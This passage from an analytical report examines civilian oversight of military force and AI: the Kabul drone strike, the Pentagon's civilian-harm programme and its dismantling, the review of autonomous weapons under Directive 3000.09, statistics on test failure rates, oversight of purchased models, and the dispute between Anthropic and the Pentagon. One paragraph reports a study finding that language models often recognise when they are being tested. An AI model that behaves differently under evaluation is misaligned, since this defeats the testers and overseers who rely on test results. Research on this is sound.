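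The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old employee of an American aid group. A drone had followed him through the city because the military suspected he had visited an Islamic State safe house. The New York Times found security-camera footage of him loading water canisters into the car, according to The Week's *US ‘righteous’ drone strike in Afghanistan killed aid worker, not IS terrorist* (2021). The military had mistaken the canisters for bombs. From the air, a man loading water into a car looks much the same as a man loading explosives, but the difference could be seen in footage from ground level.

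The Washington Post and CNN also investigated. On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, called the strike a mistake and apologised (Los Angeles Times, 2021). The strike had killed as many as ten civilians, seven of them children.

The military had begun its own inquiry soon after the strike, so it might have reached the same conclusion without the press. But it had told the public something false, and it corrected itself only after reporters published their evidence. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the reporters were a fire alarm. They could work quickly because they could reach the scene and talk to neighbours, and because the victim's employer was American. Razzo's family, by contrast, lived under Islamic State rule, and he waited 17 months for an email from the coalition expressing regret. Gnych and Purkiss (2021), writing for Airwars, called on the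 United States to review hundreds of other events in which it had probably killed civilians.

The New York Times had to sue to obtain 66 redacted pages of Central Command's inquiry, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). An earlier military review had blamed errors and found no criminal negligence. Common Dreams reported that officials knew civilians had probably died and "lied" about it. To prove a lie, an overseer would have to establish what each official knew when he spoke. Officials who know that a strike killed children may still believe that the driver was a militant.

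### Afghan figures that misled, and figures that disappeared

Civilian deaths can be counted if investigators have access. Claims that a war is going well are harder to check because the government making them often chooses how to measure success. Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) to oversee US spending in Afghanistan. It was the only one of 73 federal inspectors general that was not part of a larger agency. It also worked with an independent Afghan oversight organisation, whose staff could go to places too dangerous for US government employees.

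John Sopko, who headed SIGAR, told Congress in January 2020 that agencies had a "pervasive tendency to overstate positive results". His examples in *U.S. Lessons Learned in Afghanistan* (Sopko 2020) come mostly from USAID, the civilian aid agency, so they are not evidence about combat reports, but they do show how a number can be misleading even if nobody made it up.

USAID claimed that Afghan life expectancy had risen by 22 years between 2002 and 2010, but did not disclose that its starting point was an estimate based on limited data. A later World Health Organization report put the increase at six years for men and eight for women. USAID also reported that maternal mortality had fallen by 80 per cent, but the starting figure came from a survey of four of Afghanistan's 360 districts. Its school enrolment figures came from the Afghan government, and it had done little to verify them. An overseer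 could have found all three weaknesses by asking for the source of the first number in each comparison.

In 2013 Sopko asked the Pentagon, the State Department and USAID to list their ten most and ten least successful reconstruction projects and explain how they had judged them, but none did. SIGAR's *What We Need to Learn* (2021) later concluded that money spent had become the main measure of success. Spending is easy to count, but a high total may reflect only a project's expense, not its success.

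In 2017, the US command began withholding data on Afghan forces, including figures that SIGAR had recently been allowed to publish, according to the watchdog group POGO (2017). The Afghan government had asked to keep the casualty figures secret, and an army at war has reason to hide its weaknesses from the enemy. But Sopko pointed out that the Taliban already knew which districts they controlled, so keeping that information secret protected little. Defense One (2019) reported that members of Congress could still read the restricted data in a classified annex.

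The command stopped assessing control of districts in 2019, which did more lasting damage to oversight than secrecy does. A legislator with a clearance can read a secret figure, and a later government can release it, but nobody can go back and collect a figure that the command never recorded.

### The American plan for civilian harm

Congress ordered the Pentagon in 2018 to develop a policy on civilian casualties. In August 2022, after press reports on botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon published a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, according to Just Security. The department was to complete the plan's 133 actions, grouped under 11 objectives, by the end of September 2025.

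Several of the actions addressed failures like those in Mosul and Kabul. Commands would set up cells to assess reports of civilian harm. "Red teams" would question whether targets had been correctly identified, because analysts tend to see what they expect. A shared data platform would store reports, assessments and investigations in a standard form. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would advise commands and preserve what they learned, and Congress has required the defence secretary by law to keep it operating.

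The DoD Office of Inspector General found in its review of 13 May 2026 that, by February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives, or six by the count in the review's appendix. The department had created the centre, issued a department-wide policy and updated its targeting doctrine, but it had completed none of the objectives by the deadline.

Some delays were unrelated to a change of policy. Components struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee of senior officials did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years into the plan. The review describes the data platform as on track for first use in October 2025, but its appendix reports that user testing had found the platform unusable.

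The programme then began to shrink. In February 2025 the acting undersecretary for policy and the secretary of the army separately proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre, and in May the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring it. By April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision on the proposals, but the department was already dismantling much of the programme:

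- **Staff:** The centre lost many of its people and leaders, and commands reassigned or lost staff who worked on civilian harm. One command had largely given up the work by March 2025.
- **Data:** The army stopped funding the platform, which was meant to help the centre fulfil three of its nine legal purposes.
- **Steering meetings:** By September 2025 the committee had not met since the previous December.

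The evaluators also had trouble obtaining evidence. Policy officials refused to let them observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool for tracking the plan. One official told them that the tool's data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff said it had verified the commands' progress by other means, but the evaluators said the Joint Staff supplied no additional evidence to support its objections. Although the inspector general works inside the department, it had to take part of the department's account on trust.

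### The department's response

The review concludes that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires. It recommends a plan for meeting the law that covers the people and tools needed and the risks of going without them. Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary for policy, rejected the need for such a plan, saying that the department had appointed the senior civilian official the law demands and that the centre still had full-time staff. The DoD Office of Inspector General answered that the official must also oversee compliance and that the centre has specific duties.

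The Joint Staff asked the evaluators to delete several criticisms and to write that the department was still meeting its legal duties. But it stood by its own warning that cutting the programme would increase the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. It partly agreed with a recommendation to speed up the delivery of sample guidance and training to commands, but wanted to remove the word "expedite". The inspector general listed both recommendations as unresolved.

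Others went further than the review. Representative Adam Smith told the army's leader at a hearing that he was "in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Wes Bryant, formerly the centre's chief of harm assessments, called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage. He has inside knowledge but also a grievance, because he was one of more than 30 people the department pushed out. In July he told The Intercept (2026) that the department kept the centre open so that it could say it was following the law, and that the centre had almost no influence on operations. Colby's statement that the centre still has full-time staff does not contradict this.

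The cuts also affect how well the military can answer questions about a current war. In the week of the review, the commander of the war with Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The data platform would only have stored what investigators found, so it would not have provided those means by itself. But the military has better satellites than reporters do, and reporters had already used satellite images and interviews to establish a good deal about the school in Minab.

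In this case, officers wanted to keep a check on their own conduct, and a civilian removed it. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that Hegseth asked the top commanders about cutting the civilian-protection programme soon after taking office, and senior officers advised him to keep it. Because civilians have the right to be wrong, officers had to accept his choice, but he must still carry out the duties that Congress has written into law. By August, the backlash had raised the possibility of partly restoring the programme. Colby has promised to finish reviewing the department's policy by the end of December 2026.

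## Reviewing an autonomous weapon before it is fielded

Khan and Gopal counted the dead in Qaiyara after the bombing. Civilians can also step in before an autonomous weapon is used, because somebody has to decide whether the armed forces may field it, meaning make it available for real operations. That decision matters more than it does for an ordinary bomb, because the weapon may later attack targets that no person has individually approved. A fault that the reviewers miss may first show up in an attack on the wrong people.

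The American procedure comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision made a vague process clear without adding major new limits on autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite the directive, so a new text may have replaced the 2023 procedure.

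### Which weapons need senior review

Autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials unless they fall under an exemption. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this approval. Under the directive, choosing a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, counts as selecting a target, but choosing a type of target, such as any tank of a certain model, does not.

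| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that searches an area and attacks any enemy radar it finds | Yes | It selects its own targets, and no exemption covers it |
| A missile that homes in on a ship an operator has chosen | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator supervises | No | It defends a crewed ship by hitting objects, and the operator can stop it |
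| A similar gun that protects an uncrewed vessel | No | A separate exemption covers supervised defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels |
| A jammer that selects enemy equipment to disable without physical force | No | It is non-lethal and aimed at equipment |
| The ship's gun, modified to fire at enemy swimmers | Yes | The exemption does not cover attacks on people |

The directive does not apply at all to mines, unarmed vehicles or cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. The directive also does not cover systems that are not weapons, which probably include stand-alone targeting software such as Maven.

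An approved weapon needs a new review if changes make its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those covered by the officials' approval. The directive sets no threshold for a substantial difference.

The services decide whether to submit a weapon for review. A working group of Pentagon staff can advise them on whether a weapon needs review, but only if they ask. Officials are supposed to document each decision to treat a weapon as exempt. An overseer should ask for those documents, because a weapon wrongly classed as exempt never reaches the senior reviewers.

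### Who signs, and what they check

The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A third official must also approve it at each stage. This is the undersecretary for research and engineering before development and the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

Civilians therefore provide two of the three signatures each time. But all the signatories work inside the department, and the undersecretaries for research and acquisition also run the offices responsible for developing and buying weapons. The Pentagon's chief operational tester and its lawyers have representatives on the working group but do not sign.

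| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, training and doctrine allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon is designed to finish its attacks within the limits its users intend, or else break off or wait for an operator | No separate check, though the general testing rules cover it |
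| Bystanders | The design and planned use take account of risks to non-targets | Testing reflects how much harm a mistaken attack could do |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and their effects | Safeguards work, and a monitoring system can detect changes in use or surroundings |
| Tests | A realistic plan exists | Tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that engineers can correct the software quickly |
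| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

The officials who conduct the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver. A waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality.

For years outsiders could not tell whether anyone used the procedure. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official told civil society groups that he could not comment on individual systems. The armed forces might have had no weapon that needed review, or they might have kept the reviews secret. Congress later addressed part of this problem in the defence act for fiscal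 2025, which requires annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open

The directive's glossary defines "operating state" and "target selection" but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a paper for United Nations talks in 2018, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. That is reasonable up to a point, since a gun defending a ship at sea may have to fire within seconds, while a drone looking for lorries near a town can usually wait.

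Suppose the minister's air force proposes a drone that hunts missile launchers. A commander could approve each launcher as a target, approve a 20-minute search of a valley that analysts have just checked, or release 50 drones over a province for a week. Officials could call any of these appropriate. The directive requires the weapon to keep within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", but a commander who intends a week-long search of a province would meet that requirement. Campaigners who prefer "meaningful human control" also have to decide how much control is enough.

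The minister can write specific limits into her approval. She might allow the drone to search for no more than 30 minutes at a time, only over areas that analysts have checked that day, and away from towns. If the air force later wants to use the drone in a city, everyone can see that she hasn't approved that use.

### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews that cover the law of war.

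Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a user can direct it at a specific military target. When they review a rifle, they can mostly leave the choice of target to the soldier. In an autonomous weapon, software makes part of that choice, so the lawyers also need to know how often it mistakes a civilian lorry for a missile launcher in different surroundings. They might find the weapon lawful in an empty desert but not in a town. An overseer should then ask whether the crews' instructions include that restriction.

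Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their reviews or to admit outsiders, and the lawyers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon. They may also be short of time. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a Pentagon memo on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Under the memo, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and anyone who refuses a request must record the reasons and send them to a task force. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo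 in November.

A service gains little by repeating a safety review it already has, and there is a strong case for deciding quickly when troops are under drone attack. But many autonomous counter-drone weapons are probably exempt from senior review because they defend people or equipment against machines under an operator's supervision, so the faster ordinary reviews may be the only ones they get. If refusing a weapon takes more paperwork than approving it, busy officials also have some reason to approve it.

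### What a clean test record proves

A civilian who cannot read the drone's software can still study the weapon's test record. She can find out how many trials the testers ran, what they counted as a failure, where the failures occurred, and whether operators managed to stop it when they tried.

Suppose the drone attacks only missile launchers in *n* independent trials. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

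**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, fewer than one test series in twenty would be this clean.

| Trials, all without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures to expect in 1,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100 |
| 300 | about 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1 |

The air force needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the drone fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the drone fails once, the air force needs about 4,700 trials in all, and if it fails twice, about 6,300. At an invented price of $20,000 a trial, 3,000 trials would cost $60 million, which may be more than the air force planned to spend on a batch of cheap drones.

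The minister also needs to know about test series that the developer abandoned. A drone that fails once in 1,000 uses has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. But a developer who starts again after every failure has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one clean series in 20 attempts. If testers notice only half of the mistaken attacks, the upper bound on the failure rate also doubles, to about 6/*n*.

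Trials cannot determine what failure rate is acceptable. The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It gives no figure, but it makes the undersecretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds. A rate of one in 1,000 might be tolerable over open sea but not beside a school. The minister can choose a threshold without being an engineer, and she should do so before she sees the trial results.

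### Why the result may not hold in war

The 3/*n* rule applies only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of real use. If testers film 30 scenes and run the software on each 100 times, they have 3,000 results but probably not much more evidence than 30 trials would give.

New terrain weakens the result in the same way. Suppose the air force runs 2,700 of its 3,000 trials in desert and 300 in towns, all without a failure. For a war fought in towns, only the 300 urban trials are directly relevant, and with those alone the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Testers can run many more trials in simulation, but a simulated town contains only what its designers thought to include.

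An enemy also chooses the conditions. If the drone mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher only when the lorry carries long pipes under a tarpaulin, random testing might never reveal the flaw. An enemy who discovers it can load lorries that way every day, either to waste the drones or to make their owner kill civilians. The directive therefore calls for tests against adversaries who adapt. Testers trying to fool the drone may find such a flaw sooner than thousands of ordinary trials, but if they find none, the result doesn't give a numerical bound on the failure rate like 3/*n*.

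After a software update, the air force has a drone that nobody has tested in exactly that form. Under the directive, engineers must check that the change has not damaged critical safety features, and the chief operational tester can require more trials for new behaviour. If the change was small, the earlier trials still provide some evidence, but engineers have to judge how much. The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram the weapon quickly, so in wartime updates may come weekly. This lets engineers fix faults, but it also means that test results go out of date sooner.

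Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, which matters if they then behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues had models sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. The result concerns language models, which armed forces might use to suggest targets, and does not show that image-recognition software in a drone can recognise tests.

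### Human soldiers are tested imperfectly too

No air force puts a pilot through 3,000 trials before a first combat mission. Pilots also meet new terrain and enemies who try to deceive them, and they perform differently when tired or afraid. If a minister demands near-certainty about the drone but accepts much weaker evidence about pilots, more civilians may die.

The minister has good reason to compare the drone with the crews it would replace, partly because a comparison can take fewer trials than showing that the drone's failure rate is below a fixed limit. Suppose crews and drones face the same 300 scenes, and the crews attack the wrong object 12 times and the drones three times. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. The minister could reasonably conclude that the drone did better in scenes like these, although the trials come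 nowhere near showing that its failure rate is below one in 1,000.

Comparing the drone with human crews requires an accurate figure for the civilian harm the crews cause, and armed forces often lack one. The coalition's figure for Iraq, for example, was probably far too low. If the air force used a figure like that, it might reject a drone that was safer than its pilots.

Drones and people also fail differently. Every copy of the drone runs the same software, so the same flaw can cause a thousand of them to fail on the same day. Crews usually make different mistakes, unless they depend on the same faulty source. Instructors also have long experience of how trained people cope with the unexpected, and a pilot can explain a strange decision afterwards. Even if drones and pilots fail equally often on average, the minister may therefore prefer pilots, or limit how many drones fly before somebody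 has reviewed the first results.

### Who does the testing

The manufacturer and the service that wants the weapon usually run most of the trials, and both benefit if it passes. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 as a more independent check. The director is a civilian who reports to the defence secretary and to Congress.

Under Directive 3000.09, the office develops testing standards for autonomous weapons, and it approves operational test plans for major programmes and others on its list. A cheap drone may fall into neither group. It must still go through rigorous testing, but its own military service may be the main judge of the results.

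In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff from 94 to about 45, James O'Donnell reported in MIT Technology Review that June. The Pentagon said an internal review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is likely in an organisation of that size, but a second set of testers must repeat some work to check the first. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee wants the office to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt.

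The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The division that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

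Ten officials cannot represent 300 projects. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and they included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons. But for an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, an answer of "don't know" would be a reason to refuse fielding, because the reviewers must verify that monitoring is in place.

A new organisation may take over some of the testing. Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes together, with a target of 1 October 2027 for its first operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A congressional staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that the Senate's defence bill would give a drone command "some test and evaluation authorities". A command close to the fighting could learn quickly what fails there. But a command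 charged with building up unmanned forces rapidly would have an interest in good test results, so it could not replace the independent office.

### More money and a directive due for change

For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration requested $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which develops uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons. That is more than 240 times the group's budget the year before, which was $225 million according to Navy Times.

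Little of that increase may arrive. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration sought $53.6 billion for drone production through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority. This appears to be most of the same money. Senate appropriators proposed an additional $3 billion for the group through the ordinary budget. By early December the reconciliation bill no longer seemed able to pass, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Even $3 billion would be more than 13 times the group's budget for the previous year. Nobody has proposed a similar increase for the independent testers.

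At a Senate hearing on the request, Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", citing better technology, adversaries' capabilities and lessons from the war with Iran. He expected the policy to change more often. Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, wanted Congress, rather than companies, to set the limits.

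Ernst and Michael agree that the directive is out of date, but they may disagree about what should replace it. Ernst worried that policy was lagging behind the weapons. An official under pressure to match an adversary may want faster approvals. Michael's post also makes him one of the officials who must approve each weapon before development, so he has an interest in how demanding that review is.

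### The bills in Congress

A law would be harder for the Pentagon to change than a directive. In July 2026 Representatives from both parties introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. It would require the defence secretary to:

- identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force that involves an autonomous or AI-enabled system;
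- ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use;
- for five years, have a commander or operator verify each target with a source that AI did not exclusively generate;
- report to Congress after a year, including on how far the rules had prevented or delayed the use of force.

The bill would exempt missile defences and other systems that intercept incoming weapons. It goes further than Directive 3000.09 in one respect, by covering AI-enabled systems such as targeting software.

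Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that Don Beyer, the bill's main sponsor, said no machine should have the power to decide by itself to kill a person. The bill's text is weaker because it joins oversight and approval with "or", so a person who supervises a group of drones without approving each target might satisfy it. The check on targets also has a gap, because a human analyst's old database entry is not exclusively AI-generated. The outdated record of the Minab compound could therefore have counted as confirmation. Congress could close this gap by requiring that the confirming source be recent and independent of the one that suggested the target.

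The bill regulates use and adds no testing requirements. A similarly named Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, deals with design and safety.

The annual defence bill has a better chance of becoming law. The Senate committee's version, which Liang describes in detail, would write the directive's review process into law. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements that an inspector could check. Operators must be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would ban using autonomy or AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would also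 ban lethal force without appropriate human judgment.

The records may be more useful to an overseer than the declarations about judgment. A committee could compare the failures in the central record with the failure rate that the reviewers accepted. But the Pentagon would compile the record, so the committee would need a way to check for missing incidents. The same bill urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, which would give the testers more to examine.

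The House version would instead require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would give the department more discretion. The House passed that version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. By mid-November the Senate had not passed its own. If Congress does not pass a compromise before 3 January 2027, both versions will expire and the new Democratic committee leaders will have to start again, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

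The fiscal 2026 defence act already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Legislators could ask for those assessments without waiting for the new bill.

### Britain's call for parliamentary scrutiny

In *Proceed with Caution* (December 2023), the UK House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems argued that Parliament should be at the centre of decisions about developing and using autonomous weapons. It said Parliament needed enough information and time to anticipate problems instead of reacting to them. The committee accepted that some material was sensitive, but said ministers must not use secrecy to avoid accountability. It also urged the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon.

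In its February 2024 reply, the government accepted that parliamentary scrutiny was important but relied on Parliament's existing channels. It declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. Without one, the ministry decides what to count when a member of Parliament asks how many such weapons Britain is developing, though a minister can fairly object that a fixed definition may soon be out of date. The American directive has a definition, and its weak points are the exemptions and the undefined standard of judgment.

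Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so its lawyers must review new weapons under Article 36. But members of Parliament would need the test results, not just a finding that a weapon is lawful, to judge how often it fails and whether the country should buy it. The company that built the weapon may hold much of that data.

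## Overseeing military AI that private companies build

When a minister asks how often her air force's targeting software makes mistakes, the officers may have to ask the company that sold it to them. Officers already know more than the minister, and when the military buys AI, the supplier may understand the system better than the officers do. But the supplier often doesn't know how the officers use it, so neither can give her a full answer alone.

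Suppose the software looks for missile launchers and examines 1,000 civilian lorries a day. In the supplier's tests, it mistook 2 per cent of lorries for launchers in desert images and 12 per cent in images of towns. Nine-tenths of the test images showed desert, so the supplier truthfully advertises an error rate of 3 per cent, or 30 false alarms a day. But in the war the air force is fighting, half the lorries are in towns and half are in desert, so the error rate is 7 per cent, or 70 false alarms a day. To work out the real figure, the minister needs the supplier's error rate for each setting and the air force's information about where the lorries are.

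### Who knows what about a purchased model

A 2026 lawsuit shows how this knowledge can be divided. The American company Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model (software that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to answer questions or carry out tasks). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms.

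Anthropic trains the model. The Pentagon and cloud companies then test each new version before approving it for operations, partly by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. After delivery, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, so an overseer should ask whether anybody in government reads them. These technical details come largely from Anthropic's declarations, which the government did not rebut.

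An overseer of purchased AI needs at least four things, and different parties can refuse them.

| What to demand | Who holds it | Who can refuse, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Test records, with failures listed by setting | The supplier has the tests from development, and the military has its own | The supplier may claim trade secrets, and the military may classify its results |
| Notice of changes | The supplier knows what it changed, and the military knows when it installed the new version | The supplier, if the contract does not require notice |
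| Usage logs | The military and the companies that run its platforms | The military, because logs reveal operations |
| Access for independent evaluators | The supplier controls the model, and the military controls the systems that use it | Either one |

A minister can insist on all four before she signs the contract, but afterwards the supplier can refuse on the grounds that it never agreed to them. Legislators are not parties to the contract, so they have to get the records through the ministry or compel somebody to produce them. They also have to know which company to ask, because the maker of a language model may know little about the targeting tool that another company has built around it.

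Notice of changes is especially important for a model like Claude, because Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. A minister who hears that the air force has "updated" such a model should therefore ask which tests the air force has repeated.

### The competence–control trade-off

A government could build its own AI to avoid depending on suppliers, but that AI might be worse. Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that states cannot have both the most capable private experts and the most control over them. Strict rules and close supervision reduce the independence and speed that made the companies worth hiring. If the state leaves companies alone, they may neglect the technology it needs, or develop or sell technology in ways it does not want. This resembles the problem described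 in agency theory, with companies as the agents.

How a state handles the trade-off depends on two pressures. Rapid technological change makes it rely more on companies, while strong competition with a rival power makes it want more control. The table lists the four combinations and the period in which Johansen and Kruck find each one in US policy on autonomous weapons.

| | Moderate competition between powers | Strong competition between powers |
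|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | The state and companies pool their expertise (1990s) | The state builds its own expertise so that it can do without companies (mid to late 2010s) |
| **Strong technological change** | The state relies on voluntary codes and a few flexible contract terms (2000s to mid-2010s) | The state hires companies but imposes binding rules, monitoring and penalties (early 2020s) |

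In the 1990s the United States outspent China on defence by about 13 to one, and AI was advancing slowly. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded joint work with companies and universities. Over the next decade annual AI patents almost tripled, and the government largely let companies regulate themselves. The army treated Boeing almost as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a plan for a network of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and eventually cancelled the programme. A RAND evaluation found that this relationship had made oversight difficult, especially where the government had fewer skilled staff than Boeing.

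By 2015 the American lead in defence spending had shrunk to 3.7 to one. The Pentagon tried to build more expertise of its own, but companies could offer better jobs to the people it needed. In the early 2020s the Pentagon turned back to companies under stricter rules, such as a list of approved drones and a ban on buying Chinese ones. Johansen and Kruck expect this arrangement to cause dissatisfaction too, because each earlier one led to another reform.

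The theory fits these four periods, but each combination appears only once, in one country. Johansen and Kruck show that party politics explains the changes less well, since light regulation continued from President Bush to President Obama and the effort to build state expertise peaked under Trump. Their measure of technological change is more doubtful. They call it moderate in the mid to late 2010s, partly because patent numbers levelled off, but in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

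The theory is also about the state's control over companies, which is different from civilian control of the military. A defence ministry could dictate every term to its suppliers and still tell the legislature nothing about how the armed forces use what they buy.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government worked under these limits for about two years. During that time it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

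That autumn the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare. The company also believed that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract allow any lawful use.

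In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to letting a company decide. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. Anthropic's head of policy gave this account of the meeting, and the government did not dispute it.

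Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, gave two more specific reasons. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, and wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identify the operation as the capture of President Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop that use.

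Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept his terms. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without its limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, adding that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

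The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal decisions on 3 March, and the Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

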